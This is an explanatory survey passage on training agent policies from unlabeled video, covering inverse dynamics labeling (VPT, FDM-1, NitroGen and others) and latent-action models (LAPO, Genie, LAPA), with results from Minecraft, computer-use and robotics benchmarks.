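# Learning human behavior priors from unlabeled video

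## What is a behavior prior, and why must actions be inferred from video?

A behavior prior is a policy that a neural network has learned by imitating recorded human behavior. A policy is a rule that gives the probability of each action an agent might take, given what it has observed. Developers can use a behavior prior as it is or train it further for a particular task. The idea follows the example of language models, which first learn from a huge amount of human text and are then trained for specific jobs. People have also put an enormous amount of video online in which they play games, use software and handle objects, and an agent could in principle learn from it to do the same things. But a video shows what happened without recording which keys the person pressed or which forces the hand applied, so a model has to infer these actions.

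### Observations, actions and policies

Suppose a person playing Minecraft, a video game set in a world of blocks, chops down a tree. Researchers who work with the game usually divide play into steps of a twentieth of a second. At each step, the observation is the frame the player sees, and the action is the combination of keys and mouse buttons the player holds, along with any mouse movement. A single frame leaves out much that matters, such as a zombie that may be behind the player, so the policy also uses earlier frames. When a half-broken trunk is in the middle of the screen, a competent policy puts nearly all of its probability on holding down the attack button.

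Behavioral cloning trains a policy by supervised learning on recordings that pair what the demonstrator (the person being imitated) saw with what they then did. Training adjusts the network to make the recorded actions as probable as possible by minimizing the sum over all steps t of −log π(a_t | o_1, …, o_t), where π is the policy, a_t the recorded action and o_1 to o_t the observations up to that point. If players kept attacking in 99 out of 100 situations like the one with the half-broken trunk, the policy with the lowest loss would give attacking a probability of 0.99. With enough data, cloning therefore reproduces how often people take each action, including how often they hesitate or make mistakes.

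In reinforcement learning (RL), an agent learns by trial and error, without a demonstrator. The environment returns a number called a reward (say, one point per log), and training raises the probability of actions that led to more reward. Yang, Nachum and colleagues (2023), in *Foundation Models for Decision Making*, define the aim as maximizing the expected sum of rewards, with later rewards counting for less. They also note that an agent starting without any prior knowledge usually needs a great deal of practice and learns behavior that transfers poorly.

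Training a language model on text amounts to behavioral cloning. The observation is the text so far, the action is the next word, and any document contains both. OpenAI drew this comparison when it announced its work on Minecraft video, which lacks "action labels". Online platforms for chess, Go and StarCraft have logged every move, and researchers have used those logs to clone players' behavior, but most other activities have no such logs at scale. The problem is worst in robotics, as *From Video to Control* (Zheng, Ouyang and colleagues, 2026) describes: there is plenty of video of people handling objects, but the motor commands a robot would need are scarce and expensive to collect, and the human body in the video differs from the robot's.

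### Why trial and error fails from scratch

Without recordings to learn from, an agent struggles to discover tree-chopping through RL. *Video PreTraining (VPT)* (Baker, Akkaya and colleagues, 2022), the OpenAI project that first applied imitation from unlabeled video at very large scale, explains why. Gathering one log takes 60 consecutive attack actions, or three seconds of play, even for an agent that already faces the tree. The game description in *Auto MC-Reward* (2023), which used language models to design rewards for Minecraft, also gives 60 steps as typical for breaking a block. An agent that attacks with probability one half at each step succeeds on a given attempt with probability (1/2)^60, about one in 10^18. At twenty steps a second, it would need an average of about 3.7 billion years of play to produce an unbroken run of that length. Until it does, it earns no reward for logs,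 so RL cannot reinforce the behavior.

If a policy has learned from people to hold the button down, and attacks with probability 0.99 at each step, the same calculation shows that it gets the log on 55 percent of attempts. Even at 0.9, it succeeds about once in 560 attempts, which is often enough for RL to learn from. A prior, in this sense, is the behavior an agent brings to a task before it has learned anything from that task. Every RL agent has one, and by default it is close to random button-pressing.

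The coin-flipping agent is a simplification, since a real RL agent changes as it trains and may collect easier rewards on the way. Baker and colleagues trained a randomly initialized RL agent with rewards for each item on the route to a diamond pickaxe, and it did hardly better. It sometimes obtained sticks by breaking leaves but never learned to collect logs reliably.

RL from scratch can work in Minecraft if the controls are made easier. The standard example is *Mastering Diverse Domains through World Models* (2023), which introduced the third version of an agent called Dreamer and reports that it found diamonds with no human data. Its experiments made blocks easier to break, because a policy with randomness in it struggles to keep a key pressed for long. RL from scratch fails with the mouse and keyboard that people use, and an agent needs those controls to learn from videos of people.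 Outside games, RL from scratch faces another obstacle. *Training Agents Inside of Scalable World Models* (2025), on a later Dreamer agent, points out that running a half-trained policy on a physical robot is often infeasible, because someone has to keep it safe, reset the scene after each failure and supply rewards in real time.

### Two ways to recover the missing actions

One remedy is to label the video. An inverse dynamics model (IDM) infers the action taken at a given moment from the frames before and after it. If the cracks in the trunk have spread from one frame to the next, the player was holding attack; if the whole scene has slid to the right, the player moved the mouse to the left. Training an IDM requires some recordings with the real key presses attached, but far fewer than behavioral cloning would. The trained IDM then predicts the actions in a much larger collection of unlabeled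 video, and behavioral cloning uses these predictions, called pseudo-labels, as if they were recorded actions. VPT used this method on Minecraft videos from the web.

The alternative is to invent a vocabulary of actions from the video itself. A latent-action model learns to compress the changes between two frames into a short code, the latent action, and to predict the later frame from the earlier one and the code. The codes have no preset meanings, but one may come to stand for spreading cracks and another for a view that swings to the left. An agent can then learn from video alone which code tends to come next. It still cannot play, because the game accepts key presses and not codes. An action decoder has to translate between them, and learning that translation takes a modest amount of labeled data or practice. Zheng and colleagues see a weakness in the codes themselves, which may mix changes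 that the agent can control with changes that it cannot, such as a cow wandering past the tree.

### Inferring the last action and predicting the next

Both remedies assume that it is easier to tell what a person has just done than what the person will do next. Baker and colleagues argue that cloning is harder because it can use only past frames, since an agent in the middle of a game has no future frames to consult. A cloned model must therefore estimate what the player wants, such as wood for a house or a way through the forest, and how the player will go about getting it. An IDM works on finished recordings, so it can also use the frames that show the outcome. It has to model how the game responds to the controls, and the mechanics of a game are much simpler than the range of things people do in it. When Baker and colleagues trained both kinds of model on the same labeled recordings, the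 IDM was about a hundred times as data-efficient.

*On the Sample Efficiency of Inverse Dynamics Models for Semi-Supervised Imitation Learning* (Morin, Byeon and colleagues, 2026) attributes the IDM's advantage to two separate causes and isolates each in small experiments. The first is that an IDM can be a simpler function than a policy. Suppose a demonstrator walks through a maze without ever bumping into a wall, and the observation is the walker's position. Subtracting the old position from the new one gives the action, so a move of one square to the right means the action was "right". A linear classifier, one of the simplest models, can express this rule for a maze of any size. The correct next move, however, depends on the layout of the whole maze, so a policy that sees only the current position more or less has to memorize the route. In tests on mazes of up to 50 by 50 squares, the simple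 IDM reached perfect accuracy once it had enough samples. The simple cloned policy never did, and a larger cloned network that could reach it needed more data. Moving the exit between runs widened the difference, because a policy needs the exit's location and an IDM does not.

The other cause is randomness in the demonstrator's choices. On an open grid where the demonstrator has to get from the top left corner to the bottom right, going right and going down are usually equally good, so the demonstrator may choose between them at random. The policy then has to learn the probability of each move from a limited number of examples, whereas the IDM can infer the move from the next position. In information theory, H(a | s, s′) ≤ H(a | s), which means that, on average, knowing the situations before and after an action (s and s′) leaves no more uncertainty about the action a than knowing s alone.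 When labeled data were scarce, cloning earned less reward the more randomly the demonstrator chose, and a policy trained on IDM labels was affected much less.

Morin and colleagues also prove that, with unlimited unlabeled video and a sufficiently expressive network, a policy trained on IDM labels differs from the demonstrator's, on average, by no more than the learned IDM differs from a perfect one. Both differences are measured by KL divergence, which compares probability distributions. Real video collections are finite, and the benefit of IDM labeling varies. Across the 16 arcade-style games of the Procgen benchmark, it beat cloning by a wide margin in nine and helped little or not at all in the others. The gain tended to be larger in games where a character moves only on command than in those where momentum, gravity or moving platforms also move it, which is consistent with the complexity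 explanation. Some actions also leave no trace in the video. If a player presses "forward" against a wall, the frames before and after look the same as if the player had done nothing.

### From toy tasks to web video

Both remedies appeared in recognizable form in 2018. Torabi, Warnell and Stone (2018) had YouTube tutorial videos in mind in *Behavioral Cloning from Observation*, but their experiments were much simpler. Their agent first acted at random and recorded what each action did. It trained an IDM on that experience, used the IDM to infer the most probable action at each step of a demonstration, and trained a policy to imitate those actions. Optionally, the agent then tried out its new policy, added the new experience to the IDM's training data and repeated the process. The four tasks ranged from balancing a pole on a cart to making a simulated four-legged "ant" run. The observations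 were numerical readings instead of images, and the demonstrators were trained RL agents. The method performed about as well as methods that were given the demonstrator's actions, though it did worse on one task. The rival methods that required training in the environment after receiving the demonstration needed at least 40 times as many interactions to reach the same level.

An IDM trained on the agent's own experience can learn only from what the agent has managed to do. Small tasks hide this limitation, but in Minecraft a randomly acting agent will never break a log loose, let alone use a furnace. Baker and colleagues avoided the problem by paying people to play and recording their inputs, since people reach most of the relevant parts of the game in ordinary play.

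In *Imitating Latent Policies from Observation*, Edwards, Sahni and colleagues (2018) reversed the order, so that the model learns from observations before the agent acts. They compare this to watching a friend play a video game, which shows you the aim and the kinds of moves, and then trying the controller to find out which button does what. Their model makes one guess about the next observation for each of a small number of codes, and training corrects only the closest guess. The guesses therefore become different from one another, and one code comes to mean something like "moves right" and another "jumps". The model also learns how likely each code is in a given situation. The agent then acts to match the codes with controls. On pole-balancing and on swinging up a two-part pendulum, it equaled the demonstrator within 100 steps of practice and did much better than Torabi and colleagues'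 method. On CoinRun, a platform game that the agent sees as images, it also beat that method but fell short of the demonstrator, and some training runs failed outright. The method assumes a fixed set of distinct actions with predictable effects, and this assumption does not hold for a player using a computer mouse in a game world with wandering animals.

Researchers have since returned to learning an IDM from the agent's own experience. In *Self-Improving Video-to-Action Models* (October 2026), Ryu, Chen and colleagues addressed the exploration problem with a video model that generates the next stretch of expert play from the agent's current situation. The agent guesses which actions would produce the generated frames, executes them with some random variation, and trains its IDM on what actually happened. They report that it is the first agent to obtain an iron pickaxe in Minecraft using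 the full mouse and keyboard without rewards or recorded human actions. The method still depends on recordings of people, because the video model must first learn from them how experts play.

Behavioral cloning trains an agent only to match its demonstrators. When it learns from unlabeled video, that does not guarantee behavior that is human-like, meaning roughly what a person would do in the same situation, or bounded, meaning that it avoids what people do not do. A model has guessed the actions, the videos come from thousands of people with different purposes, and the agent can reach situations that none of them recorded. Developers who want more skill then add RL, which favors whatever earns reward. Baker and colleagues penalized their agent for diverging from the pretrained policy during RL, but they did so to keep it from forgetting useful skills. Is behavior learned from video human-like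 and bounded to begin with, and does it stay that way after RL?

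## How does inverse dynamics labeling turn video into a policy?

VPT applied inverse dynamics labeling to one game, Minecraft. Baker and colleagues trained a policy that could play with an ordinary mouse and keyboard, though it accomplished much less than the people they had recorded. Later projects have applied the method to other games and to everyday computer work, where the screen often shows less clearly what a person did.

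### Training the inverse dynamics model

Baker and colleagues hired players through a freelancing site for $20 an hour and at first asked them only to play normally. A modified copy of the game recorded twenty frames a second, along with the matching key presses and mouse movements. The IDM trained on 1,962 hours of these recordings, a mix of ordinary play and wood-collecting sessions.

The IDM takes in 128 consecutive frames, or 6.4 seconds of play, and estimates the player's action at each one. For a frame in the middle of the clip, it can use roughly three seconds on either side. The first layer of the network mixes each frame with the two before it and the two after it, which Baker and colleagues found extremely important. The network then condenses each frame into a list of numbers, and further layers combine information from anywhere in the clip. For each key, the IDM estimates the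 probability that the player was pressing it. For the mouse, it picks one of 11 ranges for horizontal movement and one of 11 for vertical movement. The ranges are narrower for small movements, because a player needs precision in menus but not when looking around.

Training the inverse dynamics model (IDM) minimizes the sum over all steps t of −log p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T), where p_IDM is the probability the model gives to a_t, the action the player actually took, and o_T is the last frame of the clip. Behavioral cloning has the same objective, except that it uses only the frames up to o_t, the current one. Because the IDM also sees later frames, it is a hundred times more data-efficient than behavioral cloning.

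On contractor recordings kept out of training, the IDM identified 90.6 percent of key presses correctly, and its mouse estimates accounted for 97 percent of the variation in the players' movements (R² = 0.97). Baker and colleagues could not check either figure on the web videos, which came without recorded inputs. The IDM probably did somewhat worse on those videos because they show different players using different settings.

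### Labeling and cloning the web videos

Searches for phrases such as "minecraft survival for beginners" turned up about 270,000 hours of video. Much of it was unsuitable because it had the player's face or a channel logo on top of the game, came from consoles or phones, or showed game modes in which players do not have to gather their own materials. Crowd workers labeled 8,800 sample frames as clean or unclean, for about $320 in total, and Baker and colleagues trained a classifier on these labels. They ran it on three frames per second of video, kept the videos that were mostly clean, and extracted the clean stretches of at least five seconds. About 70,000 hours remained.

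The IDM then labeled this video in overlapping windows of 128 frames. It lacks frames on one side at the edges of a window, so Baker and colleagues kept only the labels for the middle 64 frames and moved the window forward 64 frames at a time.

Finally, they trained a policy with half a billion parameters on the pseudo-labels, using the usual behavioral cloning objective except that each a_t came from p_IDM(a_t | o_1, …, o_T) instead of a recording. Each label therefore depends on later frames that are not part of the policy's input. Training also treats labeling errors the same way as players' choices. If the IDM mistakes one button for another in 2 percent of the frames of a certain kind, the policy with the lowest loss will press the wrong button 2 percent of the time in those frames. Training took 30 passes through the data and about nine days on 720 GPUs.

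The policy also has to represent combinations of keys. Suppose that, in some situation, half of all players walk forward while attacking and the other half step left while dropping an item. A network that chooses each key separately can match how often players press each key and still walk forward while dropping the item, which no player did. Baker and colleagues therefore had the policy make a single choice among 8,461 combinations of keys and then, if it decides to move the mouse, choose among 121 mouse movements. In their tests, policies with either design crafted about equally well, but the one that chose keys separately stood idle far more often, even though the researchers had removed idle steps from the training data.

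### Play without further training

To measure zero-shot play, Baker and colleagues ran the policy in 2,500 games of 60 minutes each, without further training or an assigned goal. It chopped down trees, turned the logs into planks, and sometimes turned the planks into a crafting table, which is needed to make most tools. It also swam, hunted animals, took items from village chests and climbed by "pillar jumping", in which the player jumps repeatedly and places a block underfoot each time.

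The policy made an average of 0.19 crafting tables an hour, compared with 5.44 for the contractors. A proficient player needs about 50 seconds, or 970 consecutive actions, to make one from scratch. The policy got no further toward better tools, but it still far outperformed the agent that Baker and colleagues trained from scratch with RL. Lack of skill may not explain the whole gap with the contractors. Someone deep into a long game has little need for another crafting table, and further cloning on videos of the first few minutes of play raised the policy's rate 2.5-fold.

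Prediction error was a poor guide to how well the policy played. Over the 30 passes, the policy's predictions for web videos kept improving. Its predictions for the contractors' recordings began to get worse after the seventh pass, but its play did not decline. Baker and colleagues suspect the two sets of predictions diverged because the contractors played differently from people on the web, or because their footage looked different.

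In a series of mostly smaller models, only those trained on more than 5,000 hours of video made crafting tables. Models trained directly on contractor recordings, using up to 1,000 hours, made none. This supports using scarce recordings to train an IDM rather than a policy, although the two sets of training data differed in source as well as amount.

### How accurate the labels need to be

Baker and colleagues also tested whether the IDM needed all 1,962 hours. They trained a series of IDMs on increasing amounts of contractor data, had each one label the same 3,000 or so hours from the opening minutes of web videos, and trained a new policy on each set of labels. When the IDM had been trained on less than 10 hours of contractor data, the resulting policy crafted nothing. Policies began making crafting tables at 50 hours, and the gains leveled off at about 100. By that measure, $2,000 worth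 of recordings would have been enough, instead of $40,000 worth.

A policy can probably tolerate many labeling errors if they are scattered. If an IDM is right 80 percent of the time and its mistakes are spread across many different actions, the right action is still by far the most common label. But more video won't correct a mistake that the IDM makes every time. The experiment also covered only early play, with one training run per setting, so it doesn't show whether 100 hours would be enough for rarer activities, such as using a furnace.

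In a more direct test on computer use, training on poor labels made a model worse. Song, Song and colleagues (2025), in *Watch and Learn*, labeled the same 53,125 YouTube tutorials twice, once with their own IDM and once with TongUI, an existing method that prompts UI-TARS, an open model built for computer use, to name the actions. On a separate test set of web interactions, the IDM got 91.7 percent of actions completely right and TongUI 72.3 percent. Song and colleagues then trained UI-TARS itself on each set of labels. On OSWorld-Verified, a benchmark of desktop computer tasks, its success rate rose from 27.3 to 31.1 percent with the IDM's labels and fell to 23.8 percent with TongUI's. On a benchmark of Windows tasks, it rose from 18.1 to 24.0 percent with the IDM's labels and fell to 12.9 percent with TongUI's.

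Noisy labels did help a model that started with almost no ability to use a computer. Qwen2.5-VL, a general model for images and text, scored 1.9 percent on OSWorld-Verified before training, 5.4 percent after training on TongUI's labels, and 13.0 percent after training on the IDM's. This may explain why imperfect labels were enough for VPT, whose policy had no skill to lose. UI-TARS was also an unusual case because the TongUI labels were its own predictions, and training on them may have reinforced its mistakes.

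### Other games and everyday computer use

Other projects have varied the source of the labels. *D2E* (Choi, Jung and colleagues, 2025) presents a single IDM for many computer games. *VideoAgentTrek* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) trains one to find clicks, typing and other actions in software tutorials. *NitroGen* (Magne, Awadalla and colleagues, 2026), a project led by NVIDIA, uses videos that show a picture of the player's controller on the screen. *The First Fully General Computer Action Model*, from the company Standard Intelligence, describes the largest collection of video and presents FDM-1, a model for computer use.

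| Project | Data for training the labeler | Video | Reported label accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| VPT (Baker and colleagues) | 1,962 hours of contractors' play | About 70,000 hours | Key presses 90.6%, mouse R² 0.97 |
| D2E (Choi and colleagues) | About 260 hours of play in many games | 1,055 hours | Keyboard 61–86% in six familiar games, 48% and 28% in two new ones |
| VideoAgentTrek (Lu and colleagues) | Screen recordings with input logs, 154 hours of them for detecting actions | 39,000 tutorials | 65.8% of 500 actions judged correct by hand |
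| Watch and Learn (Song and colleagues) | 600,000 automatically generated web interactions | 53,125 tutorials | 91.7% on interactions of the same generated kind |
| NitroGen (Magne and colleagues) | 8 million frames with artificial controller pictures | 71,000 hours, of which 40,000 kept | Buttons 96%, joystick R² 0.84 |
| FDM-1 (Standard Intelligence) | 40,000 hours of contractors' screen recordings | Corpus of 11 million hours | No figure |

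The accuracy figures can't be ranked against each other because each project tested its labels on its own data and by its own standard. Lu and colleagues tested theirs on real tutorials, the kind of video they wanted to label, which is harder than testing on held-out data similar to the labeler's training data.

Choi and colleagues' Generalist-IDM outputs timed events, such as "key W pressed at 3.2 seconds", instead of one action per step, so it outputs nothing while the player is idle. On six games from its training data, it labeled keyboard input more accurately than six IDMs each specialized for one game. It did worse on the two games it had never seen. Choi and colleagues write that it roughly matched or beat a specialist IDM on one of them, the shooting game Battlefield 6, but their table shows 48 percent keyboard accuracy without further training and 59 percent with it, against the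 specialist's 62. On the other unfamiliar game, it reached 28 percent against the specialist's 12.

To test how useful these labels were, Choi and colleagues trained models on gameplay and then adapted them to robot tasks. In a simulated object-handling test, pretraining on recorded play raised the success rate from 84.8 to 96.6 percent, but adding 1,055 hours of pseudo-labeled video lowered it to 92.2. In simulated navigation, recorded play alone did not improve on the baseline of 75.3 percent, but adding the pseudo-labeled video raised the rate to 83.3. Choi and colleagues suggest that handling objects depends on precise examples while navigation depends on higher-level planning, which would make imperfect labels more useful for navigation.

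Labeling also takes a lot of computation. According to the model page for open-world-agents' *Generalist-IDM-1B*, a high-end H100 processor needs about six seconds to label one second of video. At that speed, labeling 1,055 hours of video would take more than 6,000 processor-hours, compared with about 192 for training the IDM.

Lu and colleagues split the labeling between two models. The first finds the start and end of each action and classifies it as a click, drag, scroll or other type. The second works out details such as where the person clicked or what they typed. GPT-5, a language model, then wrote a short thought to precede each action, based on the screen and what the presenter was saying. An agent trained on this material imitates the presenter's actions as the labeling models reconstructed them, along with reasoning written by GPT-5 rather than the presenter.

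Song and colleagues trained a model with 7 billion parameters first on the labeled tutorials and then on human demonstrations with recorded actions. It completed 15.8 percent of the tasks on OSWorld-Verified, compared with 9.3 percent for the same model trained on the demonstrations alone. Stronger agents already did much better on that benchmark. Anthropic's Claude 4 Sonnet, for example, scored 43.9 percent in their tests. When they put labeled tutorials into Claude's prompt, without training it, its score rose to 45.5 percent. Showing it the video frames without the actions did not change its score.

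### Actions that the screen does not show

Copying text is the standard example of an action that an IDM can miss. Suppose someone selects a paragraph on a Mac, presses Cmd+C, and pastes it into another document a minute later. Pressing Cmd+C changes nothing on the screen, so, as Standard Intelligence points out, an observer can infer the copy only once the text is pasted. VPT's IDM would miss the connection because it sees only 6.4 seconds of video, and so would Song and colleagues' IDM, which compares two consecutive screenshots. If the person never pastes the text, even the full video won't reveal the copy command.

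A policy loses little if its training labels omit some invisible actions, such as a player pushing against a wall. But if the labels omit a copy command, the policy would learn to paste without copying anything first.

Lu and colleagues tested their action detector on 23 hours of recordings with known inputs. It found 80 percent of scrolls and 76 percent of clicks but only 8 percent of single key presses, which they counted separately from typed text. When it did report a single key press, it was right 40 percent of the time. Because these errors are systematic, single key presses are almost absent from data labeled this way, and adding more tutorials would repeat the omission. The human demonstrations in their second stage of training can partly correct this.

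Most actions in a game quickly have a visible effect. When Choi and colleagues gave their IDM no frames from after the action, its keyboard accuracy was 39 percent and its mouse estimates were almost unrelated to the real movements. With a tenth of a second of video after the action, keyboard accuracy rose to 73 percent and the correlation between estimated and real mouse movements rose to about 0.8.

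Even a visible effect may not reveal the exact input. In a shooting game, how far the view turns depends on both the player's mouse movement and their sensitivity setting, but the video shows only the turn. In Battlefield 6, the Generalist-IDM misjudged the size of mouse movements by a factor of more than three. The error almost vanished once Choi and colleagues supplied a short stretch of the player's real inputs, which web videos do not include. An IDM can also report actions that never happened. In *Inverse Dynamics Model for Action-Annotating Screencasts*, p(doom) warns that its openly released IDM for Mac screen recordings may miss or invent actions that leave no visual evidence.

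### FDM-1 and millions of hours of screen recordings

Standard Intelligence built its IDM to take in minutes of video at a time, long enough to connect many copy commands with the paste that follows. A separate network first compresses the recordings, so a model can fit more than an hour and a half of 30-frame-per-second video into a context of a million tokens (the units of data it processes).

The IDM uses masked diffusion. It starts with the complete video and a blank in place of every action. It predicts what belongs in each blank, fills in the predictions it is most confident about, and uses those to predict the rest again. By default, it repeats this for 16 rounds. If the letter K appears in a document, the model can fill in that key press early. It can also fill in a paste command first and then use it to infer where the copy command belongs. The company reports that typos were extremely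 common when it trained an IDM with a more conventional objective. One likely reason is that a letter on the screen may fit a key press at either of two neighboring moments, so a model that predicts each moment separately can enter the letter twice or leave it out. This resembles the problem of key combinations in VPT. Masked diffusion avoids it by filling in one blank before predicting the next.

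The company trained this IDM on 40,000 hours of contractors' recordings, about twenty times as much as VPT used, and applied it to a corpus of 11 million hours. It trained FDM-1 on part of that corpus. FDM stands for "forward dynamics model", which usually means a model that predicts the next observation. FDM-1 instead predicts the next key press or mouse movement from earlier frames and actions, so it is a policy trained by behavioral cloning.

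Standard Intelligence compared models trained on pseudo-labels with models trained on the contractors' recorded actions. The models trained on pseudo-labels did better in tests of hitting targets with the mouse, operating interface elements and remembering symbols. They improved more slowly in typing and in remembering words, which the company attributes to noise from the IDM. Label errors do more harm in typing because one wrong character spoils a word, whereas a mouse movement that is off by a few pixels may still reach the button.

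These results come from charts of internal tests in the company's own announcement, which has not been peer reviewed and gives no accuracy figure for the IDM. The contractor data was also so limited that the models began to repeat it early in training, and the company cut that part of the comparison short. The pseudo-labels' advantage may therefore come from the greater amount and variety of video, even if the individual labels are worse. That would still justify using them, but it would not support the company's claim that its IDM's labels are nearly as good as recorded data.

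### Displayed and recorded inputs

Some players show their inputs on screen, using software that draws a game controller in a corner of the picture and lights up each button as they press it. Magne and colleagues collected 71,000 hours of such video from 818 creators. They located the controller in each video by comparing frames with about 300 templates, and a neural network then identified the lit buttons and the positions of the joysticks. To train that network, they drew controllers onto game footage, so they knew the correct inputs for every frame. Reading inputs from the drawn controller detects a button press even when it has no effect in the game. Magne and colleagues covered up the controller before training the policy, since the policy could otherwise have copied the lit buttons without learning to play.

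Displayed inputs contain errors of their own. The display lags slightly behind the player, and players assign different functions to the same button. Magne and colleagues removed stretches with little activity, which left 40,000 hours from more than 1,000 games. The policy trained on this data completed some tasks in each of the games they tested, without further training. When they adapted it to a new game with 30 hours of data, it did up to 52 percent better on combat tasks than a model trained from scratch on the same data, and 5 percent better on tasks specific to that game.

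The method works only for players who choose to show their controller. The software first became popular among speedrunners, who try to finish games as fast as possible. More casual players now use it too, but the collection leans toward action games and includes few games played with a keyboard.

General Intuition, a start-up, uses inputs recorded along with the video, so it doesn't have to infer them. Its sister company, Medal, lets players upload clips of their games. In September, Takahashi (2026) reported in *General Intuition raises another $220M at $6.2B valuation* that chief executive Pim de Witte says the company's models have trained on "billions of action-labeled videos" and can act in environments they have never seen. He also says Medal is on course to receive three billion videos a year. These are a founder's claims, made while announcing an investment. If they are true, they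 weaken the case for IDMs in gaming, where one company can record inputs at that scale. An IDM would still be needed for video already published without recorded inputs, which includes most software tutorials.

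## How do latent-action models learn without action labels?

An IDM needs at least some recordings of real inputs to train on, but much of the world's video, such as footage of a person wiping a table, has no inputs to record. A latent-action model instead learns its own codes from the video and needs labeled actions only at the end.

### The training objective

A latent-action model consists of two neural networks that train together. The encoder takes a frame o_t and the next frame o_{t+1} and produces a code, z_t = E(o_t, o_{t+1}). The predictor takes o_t and z_t and predicts the next frame, ô_{t+1} = F(o_t, z_t). Training adjusts both networks to minimize the squared difference between the predicted and real frames, ‖ô_{t+1} − o_{t+1}‖², summed over all pixels and steps. *Learning to Act without Actions* (Schmidt and Jiang, 2023) uses this objective for a method called LAPO. The paper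 calls the encoder an inverse dynamics model (IDM) because the encoder has the same inputs as one, but training never compares its output with a recorded action and improves it only insofar as its codes help the predictor.

Without a further restriction, the model can satisfy this objective perfectly by having the encoder copy the whole later frame into the code and the predictor copy it out again. The code would then contain nothing that resembles an action, so it has to be too small to hold a frame. Since the predictor already has the earlier frame, the best use of a small code is to describe what changed. In a game where the player causes most of the changes, one very short description of a change is the action that caused it.

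The usual way to keep the code small is vector quantization. The encoder produces a list of numbers, and the model replaces it with the nearest entry in a table of such lists, called the codebook. If the codebook holds (1, 0), (−1, 0), (0, 1) and (0, −1), an output of (0.9, 0.2) becomes (1, 0), and the predictor receives only the replacement. This amounts to rounding, except that training also moves the codebook entries to where they are most useful. Rounding interferes with training, because a tiny change in the encoder's output usually leads to the same entry and so has no effect on the loss. The standard workaround is to adjust the encoder as if its output had passed through the rounding step unchanged.

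A codebook with n entries carries at most log₂ n bits per step. *Genie* (Bruce, Dennis and colleagues, 2024), a Google DeepMind project, used eight entries, or 3 bits, for video frames of 160 by 90 pixels. An uncompressed color frame of that size takes 345,600 bits, so the code cannot hold a copy of it. Each LAPO code combines eight entries from tables of 64, which gives 8 × 6 = 48 bits. That is still far less than a frame, but identifying one of sixteen buttons takes only 4 bits, so the other 44 can carry other information about the later frame.

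### A grid world with four codes

Suppose the videos show a walker on a 5 by 5 grid who moves one square up, down, left or right at each step. Each frame is a list of 25 numbers, with 1 for the walker's square and 0 for the others. If the walker is in the middle and all four moves are equally common, a predictor without a code minimizes its squared error by putting 0.25 in each of the four neighboring squares. The error is then 0.75² + 3 × 0.25² = 0.75. With two codes, one for horizontal moves and one for vertical moves, the predictor can put 0.5 in each of two squares, and the error falls to 0.5. With four codes, one for each direction, it falls to zero.

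The error would also be zero with 25 codes, but each code might then only identify the square where the walker ends up. Code 18 would mean "the walker is now in square 18", whether the walker came from the left or from above. Four codes are too few to identify all 25 squares, so they have to describe the move relative to the square where it began.

Even so, the loss doesn't require a code to mean the same thing everywhere. Code A could stand for "right" in one square and "up" in the next, and the error would stay at zero as long as the predictor learned which meaning applied where. Networks often learn a single rule that works everywhere because it is simpler. Schmidt and Jiang used vector quantization partly to encourage this, since a model with few codes has to reuse them in different situations. *On the Identifiability of Latent Action Policies* (2025) proves that the LAPO objective, with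 an added term based on the codes' entropy (a measure of how unpredictable they are), recovers a suitable set of actions under certain conditions.

Learning the codes is the first of three stages. In the second, the trained encoder assigns a code to each step in videos of people doing something worth imitating. Behavioral cloning then trains a policy on these codes as it would on real actions. If the walkers choose "right" and "down" equally often, the policy learns to give each code a probability of one half.

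The third stage fits the action decoder on a little labeled data. The encoder assigns codes to a few recorded moves, and the decoder learns which key goes with which code. If each code means the same thing everywhere, four labeled moves are enough, one for each direction. If the meanings change from square to square, the decoder also needs the walker's position, and may need an example of each of the 80 possible moves on the grid. The third stage therefore needs less labeled data when the codes learned in the first stage are more consistent.

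### LAPO, Genie and LAPA

Schmidt and Jiang tested LAPO on the 16 Procgen games and trained a separate model for each on about 8 million frames. The demonstrators were skilled RL agents, so the researchers knew the true actions and could check the codes against them. In most games, the codes formed clusters that matched the real actions closely, although one action could have several clusters. In BigFish, for example, each action had four. The match was worse in games such as CoinRun, where the screen shows only the area around the character. When the character moves, new scenery comes into view, and the encoder has to include some of it in the code so that the predictor can produce the next frame accurately.

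With a decoder trained on fewer than 256 labeled steps, the LAPO policy matched an RL agent trained from scratch for 4 million steps. However, that agent reached only 44 percent of the demonstrators' performance, and more labels didn't bring LAPO up to their level. Schmidt and Jiang attribute the remaining gap to their decoder, which received only the code, even though a code can mean different things in different situations. When they also trained the policy's last layers with rewards for 4 million steps, it matched the demonstrators on average and beat them in nine games. This makes LAPO a good starting point for RL, though the resulting policy no longer learns from imitation alone.

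LAPO's policy also doesn't preserve how often a demonstrator chose each action. It learned by minimizing the squared distance to the encoder's codes, so its best prediction is their average. If a demonstrator turns left half the time and right half the time, the average lies between the two codes and may correspond to neither turn. A policy trained to predict the probability of each code, as in the grid example, avoids this.

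Genie's policy worked that way, though training agents was a side project. Genie was mainly meant to turn a single picture into a playable world, and Bruce and colleagues trained it on 30,000 hours of web videos of two-dimensional platform games. After training, they threw away the encoder and let a human player choose the codes. The player had to find out what each code did, but the meanings, which included moving left, moving right, jumping and doing nothing, stayed the same from one picture to another. Bruce and colleagues found that using more than eight codes improved the model but made it harder to play.

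To test whether the codes could also support imitation, they used the encoder to label videos of a skilled agent playing CoinRun, a game the encoder had almost certainly never encountered, and trained a policy on those labels. To convert the policy's codes into real actions, they used a dictionary that listed, for each code, the real actions that had occurred with it in a small labeled sample. With 200 labeled steps, the policy completed as many levels as one cloned from the agent's real actions. The dictionary ignored what was on the screen, so the codes must have kept roughly the same meaning throughout the game. However, CoinRun is a platform game like those in the web videos and has few distinct actions, so this result is little evidence of how well the method would work for a computer mouse or a robot arm.

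*Latent Action Pretraining from Videos* (2024) applied the method to robots and called it LAPA. LAPA's policy is a vision-language model, a network already trained on images and text. It receives the current frame and a written instruction and predicts the next code through an extra output layer with one output per code. This training works on any video that comes with a description of the task. In the third stage, LAPA fine-tunes the policy to produce robot actions directly, whereas Genie adds a decoder and leaves the policy unchanged. LAPA's fine-tuned policy no longer predicts codes when it controls the robot.

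*ConLA* (Dai, Lan and colleagues, 2026) found that LAPA's codes often contained the wrong information. When the predictor applied a code from one pair of frames to a different scene, the prediction failed, which suggests that the code had stored what the later frame looked like instead of how things had moved. ConLA counters this with category labels for the clips, such as "picking" or "placing", so it isn't entirely free of labels. On SimplerEnv, a simulated test of robot skills, the paper reports that pretraining on human video alone outperformed LAPA by 12.5 percent and pretraining on real robot trajectories by 1.1 percent. LAPA's codes therefore seem to have been noticeably less useful than robot data in that test.

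### From a few codes to continuous ones

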